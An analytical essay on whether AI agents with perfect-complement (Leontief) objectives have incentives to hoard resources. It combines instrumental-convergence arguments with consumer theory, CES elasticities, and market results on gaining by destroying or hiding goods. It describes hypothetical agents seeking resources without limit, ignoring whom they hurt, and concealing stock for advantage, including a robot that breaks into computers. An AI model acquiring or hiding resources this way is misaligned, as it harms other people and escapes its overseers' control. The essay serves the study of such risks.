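# Perfect-Complement Objectives and the Incentive to Accumulate Surplus Resources

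## Utility functions, complements and three kinds of surplus

Perfect complements are inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes. A person with three left shoes and one right shoe has one pair, and a fourth left shoe adds nothing. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect almost any capable agent to have a motive to gather more resources than its task requires. An agent whose goal treats resources as perfect complements seems to lack this motive, but whether it really does depends on exactly how the goal is defined and on what counts as more than the task requires.

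### The claim that almost any goal gives reason to acquire resources

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives filing a tax return as a human example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone has an urge to do it, but failing to do it causes trouble that interferes with many other aims.

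The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates it with a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Money isn't part of the robot's goal, but it would buy chess books and tutors, and the robot needs computing power to choose its moves. The robot therefore has a reason to get more of both, by breaking into computers and robbing banks if that works. This argument relies on the goal being to win as many games as possible, so a different argument would be needed for a robot whose goal is to win one game.

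Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He includes resources because mature technology could turn matter, energy and time to almost any purpose. In his view, having no social rivals would not make an agent stop at some modest level. It could use extra resources for backup systems and defences, and getting more would become much easier once it could build probes that copy themselves. Even an agent that cares only about one small region of space could then have reason to harvest resources outside it.

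He also says that expansion may often not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks easy ways to acquire resources or cannot turn raw matter into something useful, and that the same may hold for an agent that competes with others of similar power. The thesis covers many goals but not all, so a single goal that gives no reason to accumulate resources would not refute it. Later work has tried to test the thesis formally. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some support for the part about resources.

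### Writing a goal down as a utility function

To see what a particular goal rewards, it helps to have the goal in numbers. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

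An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that we should expect advanced systems to behave this way because other behaviour leaves them open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Bostrom puts less weight on such arguments, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping a few, and removing them takes effort. In either case, a utility function is a useful way to state precisely what an agent wants.

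Now suppose that an agent runs computing jobs, that each job needs 2 processors and 3 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and that the agent cares only about how many jobs it runs. With c processors and m GB, its utility is

u(c, m) = min(c/2, m/3)

where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. Ten processors would do for five jobs, but 6 GB of memory will do for only two, so an agent with ten processors and 6 GB has a utility of 2. Memory is the limiting input here: it is in shortest supply relative to the proportions needed, and it alone sets the level of utility.

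Economists call this Leontief utility, after Wassily Leontief. Gutman and Nisan (2012), in *Fair Allocation Without Trade*, give the general form for any number of inputs, min(x₁/r₁, …, xₘ/rₘ), where each r is the amount of that input needed for one unit of utility. They assume that inputs are infinitely divisible, so 5 processors and 7.5 GB count as two and a half jobs. (If only finished jobs counted, the total would be rounded down, and small additions to both inputs would often not increase utility.) Leontief utility requires inputs in fixed proportions, but their broader class of "perfectly complementary" functions also covers needs that grow at different rates, such as a demand for bandwidth that rises with the square of the number of processors.

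Gutman and Nisan call a bundle parsimonious if giving up any part of it would lower utility. For t jobs, the parsimonious bundle is 2t processors and 3t GB. Any other bundle is a parsimonious one plus idle resources. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a society of language-model agents using the same arithmetic. Each agent's utility in a round is its lowest ratio of holdings to needs, and the agent then consumes every resource in proportion to that ratio. An agent with the ten processors and 6 GB above would consume four processors and all 6 GB, leaving six processors.

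That simulation is not about instrumental convergence, and the literature on instrumental convergence does not appear to discuss Leontief utility by name. The implications of fixed proportions for hoarding follow from ordinary consumer theory and some probability, and should not be attributed to any author.

### In what sense more is better

Economists distinguish weak and strong forms of "more is better", and Leontief utility satisfies only the weak one. Preferences are weakly monotone if more of every good is better, and strongly monotone if more of any single good is better, given no less of the others. Going from 4 processors and 6 GB to 5 processors and 7.5 GB raises utility from 2 to 2.5, but adding the processor without the memory leaves it at 2. Terminology varies between authors. Gutman and Nisan's "strictly monotonic" requires a gain only when every input rises, so Leontief utility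 is strictly monotonic in their sense but not strongly monotone.

This means that measuring an agent's desire for more resources one input at a time can be misleading. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should divide resources among its parts until a little more would add equally to expected utility everywhere. With 10 processors and 6 GB, another processor adds nothing and another gigabyte adds a third of a job, so the agent should put its effort into memory. But with 4 processors and 6 GB, neither another processor nor another gigabyte alone adds anything. Someone who offered this agent one input at a time would conclude that it had enough, even though two processors and three gigabytes together would add a whole job.

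### Other forms a goal can take

The table compares Leontief utility with four other objectives. Each row starts from 4 processors and 6 GB, enough for two jobs, and shows the effect of adding six processors alone and of doubling both inputs. The values come directly from the formulas.

| Objective | Formula | 4 processors, 6 GB | 10 processors, 6 GB | 8 processors, 12 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
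| Leontief | min(c/2, m/3) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Linear | c/2 + m/3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Cobb–Douglas | √((c/2) × (m/3)) | 2 | 3.16 | 4 |
| Capped, with T = 2 | min(c/2, m/3, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Homeostatic | −max(0, 4−c, c−6) − max(0, 6−m, m−9) | 0 | −4 | −5 |

(Only comparisons along a row mean anything. A linear score of 4 is not better than a Leontief score of 2.)

Under the linear objective, the inputs are perfect substitutes. One processor is worth as much as 1.5 GB of memory, whatever the agent already has, and no unit is wasted. The Cobb–Douglas function lies between perfect substitutes and perfect complements. An agent with no memory gets nothing from its processors, but once it has some memory, every further processor helps, each a little less than the one before. Complementarity therefore comes in degrees, and once an agent has some of both inputs, more of just one can be worthless only in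 the extreme case of perfect complements. If processors can substitute for memory even slightly (for example, by recomputing results that the agent would otherwise store), the extra processors in the middle column can have some value.

A capped objective reaches its maximum at a finite level of achievement. Here that level is T = 2 jobs, and further jobs add nothing. Gutman and Nisan set the cap at 1 and call this "satiable" Leontief utility, whereas ordinary Leontief utility has no maximum. A homeostatic objective has a target range, and the agent scores lower for having too much or too little. In the table, the range is 4 to 6 processors and 6 to 9 GB, and the agent loses one point for each unit above or below it.

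Taking the square root of Leontief utility, √min(c/2, m/3), doesn't change how an agent ranks bundles it is sure to get, but it does change how the agent ranks gambles. Suppose the agent can choose between two jobs for certain and a coin toss between four jobs and none. Under the original function, both options have an expected utility of 2. Under the square root, the certain option has a utility of about 1.41 and the toss has an expected utility of 1, so the agent prefers the certain option. A function that flattens out like this is concave. An agent has risk aversion in resources when it values each further unit of resources less than the one before, and so prefers a safe modest amount to a gamble on a large one. A goal can have concavity without complementarity, or the reverse, because concavity concerns how much more achievement is worth and complementarity concerns how inputs combine.

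### Unmatched surplus, proportional surplus and reserves

Suppose the agent's current task is to run two jobs, which together need 4 processors and 6 GB. The agent can have more than that in several ways, and people arguing about hoarding can easily fail to notice that they mean different ones.

Unmatched surplus is the amount of one input beyond what the available amounts of the others can use. With 10 processors and 6 GB, the agent has six unmatched processors. In general, with utility u, it has c − 2u idle processors and m − 3u idle gigabytes, and at least one of these is always zero. Fixed proportions make only this kind of surplus worthless, and only while the agent cannot exchange the idle units for what it lacks.

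Proportional surplus is more of every input, in the right proportions, than the present task needs. In the textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) call a bundle with every amount multiplied by λ the λ-multiple of the original. Eight processors and 12 GB are the 2-multiple of what the two-job task needs. The utility function min(c/2, m/3) counts jobs without limit, so it assigns the doubled bundle twice the utility. The two-job target comes from whoever set the work, and it affects the agent only if someone writes it into the objective as a cap. An uncapped Leontief agent has the same reason to grow as Omohundro's chess robot, so long as its inputs grow in proportion.

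A reserve consists of units that an agent keeps in case others fail, get lost or prove too few. The classification depends on the reason for keeping the units, so the same hardware can be classified differently. The six extra processors are unmatched surplus if all ten are certain to work, but they are a reserve if six of the ten might burn out, because the remaining four could still run both jobs. Bostrom's backup systems and perimeter defences are also reserves.

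His example of an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips suggests that a modest goal may not produce modest behaviour. After making them, the agent could still use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if acquiring resources has "no relevant cost" to the agent and nothing else offers higher expected utility, it goes on acquiring them. Capping the number of paperclips worth having doesn't limit how sure of them the agent can try to be. The benefit of another check soon becomes minute, so how far this applies to a realistic agent depends heavily on the "no relevant cost" condition.

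Two people can therefore disagree about whether a fixed-proportions agent has a reason to hoard and both be right, if one is thinking of the idle processors and the other of the 32 paperclips.

### Wanting a surplus, being indifferent to it and avoiding it

An agent wants a surplus that raises its expected utility, is indifferent to one that leaves its expected utility unchanged, and avoids one that lowers it. In the table, the linear and Cobb–Douglas agents want the six extra processors, the Leontief and capped agents are indifferent to them, and the homeostatic agent avoids them. When both inputs double, the Leontief agent also wants more, while the capped agent is still indifferent.

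An agent that is indifferent to a surplus will not necessarily leave it alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general result that if an agent gains options while keeping all its old ones at their old value, the best expected value it can attain cannot fall, but it may not rise either. Where it stays the same, taking the surplus and leaving it are equally good by the agent's own standard, so what the agent does will depend on something outside its utility function, perhaps on which option its program happens to try first.

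Small considerations can easily break ties like this. If the uncapped Leontief agent with 4 processors and 6 GB is offered two more processors, it should decline if installing them would use up even a little memory. If there is one chance in a hundred that three more gigabytes will turn up later, the processors are worth a hundredth of a job in expectation, and the agent should accept them if doing so has no drawbacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that real acquisition takes time and can provoke responses from others, and that the calculation should include those effects. An agent that declines for such reasons is avoiding the drawbacks of acquisition. Only an agent that avoids surplus itself would decline extra resources that came without drawbacks, and of the five objectives in the table, only the homeostatic one leads an agent to do that.

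The agent also counts only its own losses when acquiring resources. Omohundro remarks in his talk that a system seeking resources has no particular prior concern for whom it hurts in getting them, and the same is true of a system that merely doesn't mind having them. If the capped agent ends up with all the processors in a building while other people's jobs wait, its utility is still 2, because the formula doesn't include their waiting.

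## An agent alone with a fixed stock of inputs

Complements most plausibly remove the motive to hoard when an agent works alone and faces no uncertainty. For example, an agent with 20 processors and 30 GB of memory can run ten jobs if each job takes 2 processors and 3 GB. It wants to run as many jobs as it can, it cannot sell anything or convert one input into the other, and its machines never fail. Ten more processors would not let it run more jobs, because all the memory is already in use. If it then got 3 GB more, it could run eleven.

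*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* counts acquiring resources as a gain in power to the extent that it makes the agent more effective at pursuing its ends. The ten idle processors don't make the agent more effective, so acquiring them adds no power. A more intelligent agent in the same position would still have no use for them. Bostrom's general case for acquiring resources relies on technology that can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, which this setting rules out.

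### What one more unit is worth

The marginal value of an input is the utility that one more unit of it adds while the other input stays the same. For u(c, m) = min(c/2, m/3), it depends on which input is limiting:

- If c/2 is less than m/3, another processor adds half a job and another gigabyte adds nothing.
- If c/2 is greater than m/3, another gigabyte adds a third of a job and another processor adds nothing.
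- If they are equal, neither input adds anything by itself, but losing a processor costs half a job and losing a gigabyte costs a third.

In the balanced case, with 20 processors and 30 GB, the agent would give nothing for a twenty-first processor, but it would give up as much as half a job to keep its twentieth. An agent can therefore have a strong reason to defend its stock of an input even when it has no reason to acquire more.

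Now suppose that an hour of effort brings in either one processor or one gigabyte, and that the agent starts with 30 processors and 30 GB. It spends the first 15 hours entirely on memory, gaining a third of a job per hour, until it can run 15 jobs. After that, it needs more of both inputs to run more jobs, so it spends two of every five hours on processors and three on memory, gaining one job every five hours. A linear agent with utility c/2 + m/3 would spend every hour on processors, because a processor adds 1/2 to its utility and a gigabyte adds only 1/3, and would accumulate a very large number of them.

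Economists who study AI research describe similar bottlenecks. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), if the computing power used to run AI models grows out of proportion to human labour, bottlenecks make each additional unit of it less valuable for research. The paper also considers shortages of computing power for experiments and for training. With so many inputs, relieving one shortage may help only a little before another input becomes limiting.

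### Free surplus and small costs

If processors are free and memory cannot rise above 30 GB, then 20 processors, 30 processors and 30,000 processors all allow ten jobs. The order of a program's search might break this tie. A program that starts from the smallest holding may settle on 20, while one that starts from the largest may acquire far more processors than it can use, which is not a mistake by the agent's own standard.

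If acquiring processors takes any effort, the agent does best to acquire no surplus. Suppose acquiring each processor takes effort worth k jobs. Each of the first 20 processors adds half a job, and any more add nothing. The best number is therefore exactly 20 for any k above zero and below a half, however small. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) describes the same pattern among buyers, who always purchase goods in the same proportions and vary only the amount.

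A small amount of required effort can preserve a surplus as well as prevent one, depending on what the effort is needed for. An agent that already has ten idle processors won't return them if returning them takes any effort and keeping them takes none. If the idle processors use electricity that the agent has to work for, it will get rid of them, provided that disposal takes less work than obtaining the electricity.

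They also do very little to discourage balanced growth. If acquiring 2 processors and 3 GB takes the equivalent of a tenth of a job, the agent gains a net nine-tenths of a job each time, and the thousandth such acquisition is as worthwhile as the first.

### Growth without limit

Leontief utility rises in proportion to the scale of the whole bundle:

u(λc, λm) = λ × u(c, m)

Doubling the amount therefore always has some value, however large the amount already is. An uncapped agent of this kind would take all the processors in the world if enough memory came with them.

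Diminishing returns slow this down but don't necessarily stop it. In the production functions that *May's Instability in Large Economies* (2019) uses for firms, multiplying every input by K multiplies output by K^b. If b is a half, four times the inputs give twice the output, which is still a gain. If getting more inputs doesn't reduce utility, the agent goes on forever. If it does, the agent may stop. For example, if t jobs have a utility of √t and each extra job also reduces utility by 0.01, the agent stops at 2,500 jobs, because the next one would add only about as much as it takes away. Under ordinary Leontief utility, where each job adds a full unit, the same reduction would never stop it.

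When inputs are free, the uncapped agent stops seeking more only if the supply of some limiting input cannot be increased. Alternatively, the objective can include a cap. With a cap of T = 10, the objective becomes min(c/2, m/3, 10).

A cap and a fixed input can give the same formula for achievable utility. Suppose the agent has no cap, but its power supply can support only ten jobs. Its achievable utility is again min(c/2, m/3, 10), but it has a reason to lay another power cable, because it would then run more jobs. The capped agent has no such reason to raise T, because it judges the change by its present objective, under which eleven jobs are no better than ten.

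A hard limit can therefore redirect an agent's effort to acquire resources instead of ending it. If memory is limited to 30 GB and processors are free, the agent can try to raise the memory limit. Each extra gigabyte would support another third of a job, since the agent can get the processors to match. It could also look for ways to use less memory. If it cuts each job's memory use to 2 GB, its 30 GB will support 15 jobs, and it will want 30 processors instead of 20.

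The agent might instead find a way to substitute processors for memory. Suppose it can run a job on 4 processors and 2 GB by recomputing some results instead of storing them, and can still use the old method. Two jobs under the old method use 4 processors and 6 GB, while three under the new one use 12 processors and the same 6 GB. Eight more processors therefore allow one more job, so each extra processor is worth an eighth of a job until the agent has 60 and runs all 15 jobs by the new method. The agent no longer demands its inputs in fixed proportions, even though each method uses them that way.

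This escape depends on where the fixed proportions come from. An agent that wants matched sets of processors and memory for their own sake gains nothing from a new way of running jobs, but an agent that wants the jobs done is bound by the proportions only while it has no other method. Sometimes the proportions are only an administrative convenience. Gutman and Nisan observe that computing systems usually decide on one bundle for each job before allocating anything, even when several bundles would do.

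Economic history offers some evidence of how much replacing a limiting input can achieve. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy as a set of complementary tasks, in which even infinite output of some tasks gives only finite production overall. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private business would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity (output relative to combined inputs) from then to 2023. On this account, most of the gain came from moving more tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little alone. The draft is very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT queries to estimate when tasks were automated, so the exact result deserves little confidence.

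### How exact the complementarity must be

Few inputs are perfect complements, so it matters whether the argument survives when they are only nearly so. The usual tool for this is a utility or production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace another, from zero for perfect complements to infinity for perfect substitutes. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses a version with two equally weighted inputs to model a job made up of two tasks. Here, let x = c/2 be the number of jobs the processors could support and y = m/3 the number the memory could support. Then

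u = ((x^ρ + y^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 1 this function is the average of x and y, which ranks bundles the same way as the linear objective c/2 + m/3. As ρ approaches zero the function becomes Cobb–Douglas, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes Leontief.

In the table, the agent always has enough memory for ten jobs. It starts with 20 processors, and utility starts at 10 under every objective. The third column gives utility after the agent adds ten processors, and the fourth gives the upper limit on utility however many it adds. The last column shows roughly how many processors the agent would choose to hold if each extra one reduced utility by a hundredth of a job. All values follow from the formula.

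| Objective | σ | Utility with 30 processors | Ceiling | Processors chosen at a cost of 0.01 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (ρ = 1) | infinite | 12.50 | none | no limit |
| Cobb–Douglas (ρ → 0) | 1 | 12.25 | none | 12,500 |
| CES, ρ = −0.1 | 0.91 | 12.22 | 10,240 | 3,600 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 0.50 | 12.00 | 20 | 180 |
| CES, ρ = −10 | 0.09 | 10.70 | 10.72 | 29 |
| Leontief (ρ → −∞) | 0 | 10.00 | 10 | 20 |

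The ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1. In that case ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows, and utility approaches

(y^ρ/2)^(1/ρ) = y × 2^(−1/ρ) = y × 2^(σ/(1−σ))

which is finite. (If memory has a weight w instead of one half, the limit is y × w^(1/ρ), which is also finite.) At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, because √(xy) doubles every time the number of processors is multiplied by four.

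With ρ = −10, the agent behaves almost like a Leontief agent. Its first extra processor adds 0.22 of a job, nearly as much as the 0.25 it would add under the linear objective, but the tenth adds only 0.007. From a balanced start, the first tiny fraction of a processor has the same value per unit at every finite ρ, and it is worth nothing only when the complementarity is exact. Stronger complementarity makes the value of each additional processor fall faster. An agent with nearly perfect complements therefore still wants some unmatched surplus, but at this cost it stops after nine extra processors.

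A bounded gain can still be huge. At ρ = −0.1 the inputs are complements by the economists' definition, but enough processors could take the agent from ten jobs to almost 10,240. The same multiples appear in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note on whether AI systems could improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. It reports economic estimates of ρ for labour and capital from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the starting level. For AI research, it gives −0.2 to 0 as the most likely range, partly because people invent methods over time that make better use of whatever is abundant.

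Forethought also warns that studies often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Using those estimates to predict what happens when one input grows a thousandfold means extrapolating far beyond the data. The same warning applies to any argument that a very capable agent would soon have enough processors, because there is no data for the part of the curve where the ceiling lies.

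It can be hard to establish even whether two inputs are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they used total research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. When they used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could run, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

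The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They also assumed, from one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research used a third as much computing as training at every company in every year, and they acknowledge that this could make the experiments estimate badly wrong. On the first estimate, a research agent with a fixed staff would keep finding uses for more computing power. On the second, it would have little use for more computing power than it needed to run as many large experiments as its staff could handle, though that amount would rise as models grew.

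## An agent that can trade or convert its surplus

The agent with 20 processors and 30 GB of memory had no use for ten more processors because it couldn't get memory to go with them. Suppose it can now trade in a market where a processor and a gigabyte each cost 1. It can sell six of the ten extra processors, buy six gigabytes, and run twelve jobs on 24 processors and 36 GB. Its goal hasn't changed, and it still uses its inputs in the same fixed proportions, but the extra processors now let it run two more jobs.

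### What wealth is worth

Let p be the price of a processor, q the price of a gigabyte, and I the agent's wealth, meaning the market value of everything it owns. One job needs 2 processors and 3 GB, so it costs 2p + 3q. The agent does best to spend everything on complete sets, which gives

V = I/(2p + 3q)

Economists call V the indirect utility, the most utility that a given wealth can buy at given prices. With both prices at 1, a wealth of 50 buys ten jobs and a wealth of 60 buys twelve.

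Kang and Rasmusen (2016), in *The Transfer Paradox*, derive the same kind of demand for countries that consume apples and butter in fixed proportions. They point out that what a country owns affects its demand only through its income, so a gift of apples has the same effect as a gift of butter worth the same at the final prices. Likewise, the agent here doesn't care whether it finds ten processors or ten gigabytes if it can trade them.

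V is linear in wealth, so at these prices each extra unit of wealth adds a fifth of a job, however much the agent already has. With a cap of T jobs, V becomes min(I/(2p + 3q), T). An agent capped at ten jobs therefore gains nothing from wealth beyond 50, provided it is sure of its prices and its machines.

Trade also removes most of the difference between the Leontief agent and the other uncapped agents. The linear and Cobb–Douglas functions double when both inputs double, so at fixed prices their indirect utility is proportional to wealth as well. Ten extra processors raise wealth from 50 to 60, and therefore utility by a fifth, under all three objectives. The agents still differ in what they buy. The linear agent spends everything on processors, while the Leontief agent buys the two inputs in a ratio of two to three. The Leontief agent wants purchasing power without limit, just as Omohundro's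 chess robot wants money even though money is not part of its goal. Someone who inspected the Leontief agent's hardware might miss this, because they would find no idle processors.

### Selling at a discount

Sellers of used equipment rarely get the full price. If processors resell at half price and a gigabyte still costs 1, the agent with 30 processors and 30 GB should sell 7.5 processors and buy 3.75 GB with the proceeds. That leaves 22.5 processors and 33.75 GB, enough for 11.25 jobs.

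More generally, suppose that giving up a processor brings in r gigabytes, and the agent has k idle processors. If it sells s of them, the k − s that it keeps must match the rs gigabytes that it buys:

(k − s)/2 = rs/3, so s = 3k/(3 + 2r)

The new memory supports rs/3 more jobs, which makes each idle processor worth r/(3 + 2r) of a job.

| Gigabytes received per processor sold | Jobs with ten extra processors | Value of each extra processor, in jobs |
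| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.00 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 10.31 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 10.03 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Unmatched surplus is therefore worthless only if the agent cannot turn it into the limiting input at any positive rate. This rate is net of all fees and includes indirect routes, such as selling processors for money now and buying memory next year. A flat fee can give the agent a reason to build up a larger surplus before it sells. If using the market at all takes effort worth one job, then at half price it isn't worth selling from a surplus of five processors, which would yield 0.625 of a job, but it is worth selling from a surplus of ten.

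Whether the agent seeks more processors depends on how much effort it takes to acquire them. Suppose each takes effort worth a tenth of a job. Without trade, the agent stops at 20. If it can resell at half price, each further processor brings in 0.125 of a job, and the agent keeps acquiring them for as long as the price holds. It breaks even at a resale rate of 0.375 gigabytes per processor. Below that rate it stops at 20 again, although it would still benefit from a processor that took no effort to acquire.

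### Converting one input into another

Physical conversion works the same way. Suppose each of a robot's tasks takes one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy to move its arm and one unit of computation to plan the movement. With 100 kWh and 40 units of computation, it can do 40 tasks and has 60 kWh left over. If it also has hardware that turns 2 kWh into one unit of computation, it can convert 40 kWh into 20 units and do 60 tasks. Each further kilowatt-hour then adds a third of a task.

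Conversion may work in only one direction. If the robot had 40 kWh and 100 units of computation, it could still do only 40 tasks, because it can't turn computation back into energy, though it could sell the computation if there were a buyer. Conversion also needs equipment. If the hardware can take in only 20 kWh in the time available, the robot stops at 50 tasks. More energy is then useless until it gets more hardware, so its incentive is to acquire hardware instead.

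If technology is as versatile as Bostrom assumes, an agent can convert nearly any surplus into at least some of the resource it lacks, so fixed proportions in its final goal do little to limit what it wants. Trade, unlike conversion, depends on other people wanting what the agent has, and the price may collapse if the agent sells a very large surplus.

### When a surplus hurts its owner

Suppose agents A and B each have the utility function min(x, y). A owns only 12 units of x, and B owns only 10 units of y. In a competitive equilibrium, each agent takes prices as given and buys the best bundle it can afford, and all demand is met. A good can be left over only if its price is zero.

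If both goods had a positive price, each agent would buy equal amounts of x and y, so total demand for the two goods would be equal. But there are 12 units of one and 10 of the other, so something would be left over at a positive price, which equilibrium rules out. One of the goods must therefore be free:

- If y is free, A can keep its 12 units of x and will want 12 units of y. There are only 10, so this is not an equilibrium.
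- If x is free, A's wealth is zero. It can have as much x as it likes but can't buy any y, so its utility is 0. B keeps its 10 units of y, takes 10 units of x for nothing and has a utility of 10. Two units of x are left over, as a price of zero allows.

Now suppose A destroys 3 units of x before trading begins. That leaves 9 units of x and 10 of y, so x is scarce and y is free. A keeps its 9 units of x, takes 9 units of y for nothing and has a utility of 9, while B gets 0. Destroying only one unit would not have helped A, because x would still have been more plentiful than y. Destroying exactly two would have left 10 of each, and any price ratio would then clear the market, so A's utility could be anything from 0 to 10. If the goods are divisible, A does best to destroy very slightly more than two units, which gives it a utility of almost 10.

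A threw away a quarter of its property to get 9 units of y that B would otherwise have used, and its consumption rose from nothing to 9 units of each good. An observer might mistake this for moderation. A would have done even better by hiding the 3 units. With only 9 units of x visible to the market, y would be free, and A could take all 10 units of y and match the last one with a hidden unit of x. It would then have a utility of 10 and two units of x in store.

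If B can also destroy goods, it has reason to cut its stock to just below A's, and A then has reason to cut its own stock even lower. Each always gains by holding slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to hold nothing.

Goods that people want can also be free in larger economies. *Efficient Allocations, Equilibria and Stability in Scarf's Economy* (Randon and Simmons, 2008) studies three people and three goods, where each person wants a different pair of goods in equal amounts. If one person owns the whole supply of both goods in their pair, the third good has a price of zero and all of it goes to waste. The other two people want it but have nothing to combine it with. This outcome is efficient in the economists' sense, because nobody could help those two without taking something from the first person. Destroying the third good wouldn't help its owners either, because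 A's trick relied on B needing x, and here the person with everything else has no use for the third good.

### What economists have proved about discarding and withholding goods

The best-known example of gaining by throwing goods away comes from Aumann and Peleg (1974), *A note on Gale's example*, and doesn't involve perfect complements. Two traders have the same preferences, and one owns 20 units of x while the other owns 10 units of y. After trading, the first has 4 units of x and 2 of y, and the second has 16 of x and 8 of y. If the first trader throws away half of the x before the market opens, both traders end up with 5 units of each good. The price of x rises eightfold relative to y, which more than makes up for the first trader having half as much to sell.

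The example requires only that both traders value x at an eighth of y when they have twice as much x, and at the same as y when they have equal amounts. A CES function with ρ = −2 fits, which means an elasticity of substitution σ of one third. So the paradox doesn't need exact complementarity. For two such traders with the same equally weighted CES function, each owning all of one good, it follows from the formula (though not from Aumann and Peleg's note) that throwing away a little of one's own good pays exactly when one's share of total wealth is below

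1 − σ

In the example, the first trader starts with a fifth of the wealth, well below the threshold of two thirds, and would do best to throw away nearly 13 of the 20 units. Throwing goods away never helps a trader in this setting if σ is 1 or more, as with Cobb–Douglas preferences, but as σ approaches zero, it helps at almost any share of the wealth.

Aumann and Peleg were responding to an example by the economist David Gale. Gale's example used Leontief utility, as Kang and Rasmusen report, but it involved three traders and a gift. Kang and Rasmusen's own version has the same structure. Two countries own 100 apples each, and a third owns 200 units of butter. The first country mostly wants butter, and the second mostly wants apples. When the first gives the second 20 apples, the price of butter halves, and the first country's butter consumption rises from 80 to about 107 units. The second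 country also gains, while the butter-owning country loses a third of its consumption.

A country can move the price by destroying fewer goods than it would have to give away. In another of Kang and Rasmusen's examples, a country gives away 11.75 apples to move the price, but destroying 3.7 would have moved it just as far. Their figures imply that the gift raises the country's utility from 80 to about 92, and that the destruction would raise it to about 99. The paper is an unfinished draft with some errors in its printed formulas, but recalculation confirms these numbers. Kang and Rasmusen connect the case for destroying goods to immiserizing growth, in which a country produces more of its export and ends up poorer because the price falls. The country has market power, so like a monopolist it can gain by selling less.

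An owner can gain by destroying or hiding surplus even without complementarity. Lahiri (2008), in *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments*, uses quasi-linear preferences, where a person's payoff is their money plus the value they place on goods. His assumptions allow, for example, two people who each value their first two units of a good at 10 and any further units at 1. Suppose one owns six units and the other none. The six units exceed the four valued at 10, so the price is 1 and the owner's payoff is 24. If the owner destroys three units, they can charge 10 and their payoff rises to 30. Hiding the three units instead gives at least 33, because the owner can still use them. Lahiri adds that everyone in a finite economy has a little of this monopoly power, but that the effect is very small in a competitive one. The agent with ten spare processors should therefore normally sell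 them, since only an agent that holds a large part of the supply has much reason to hold some back.

Replacing the market with another rule for dividing goods may not remove the incentive. Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, summarises a 1979 theorem by Andrew Postlewaite about rules that are Pareto-optimal (nobody could do better without someone else doing worse) and individually rational (nobody does worse than by keeping their own goods). Any such rule lets someone gain by hiding part of their goods and recovering them afterwards in some economies, though not necessarily all. Yi shows that the result still holds without individual rationality, and also when the person recovers only part of what they hid.

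Lahiri credits Postlewaite with a similar result about destroying goods, while Yi's summary mentions only withholding. One of Lahiri's examples shows why the difference matters. One person takes all the gains from trade and pays each of the others exactly what their declared goods are worth to them. A seller has two units and values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5. If the seller declares both, they receive 1.5. If they hide one, they receive 1 for the other and keep a unit worth 1, for a total of 2. If they destroy one, they end up with only 1. Lahiri shows that under this arrangement nobody can gain by destroying goods, although some people can gain by hiding them.

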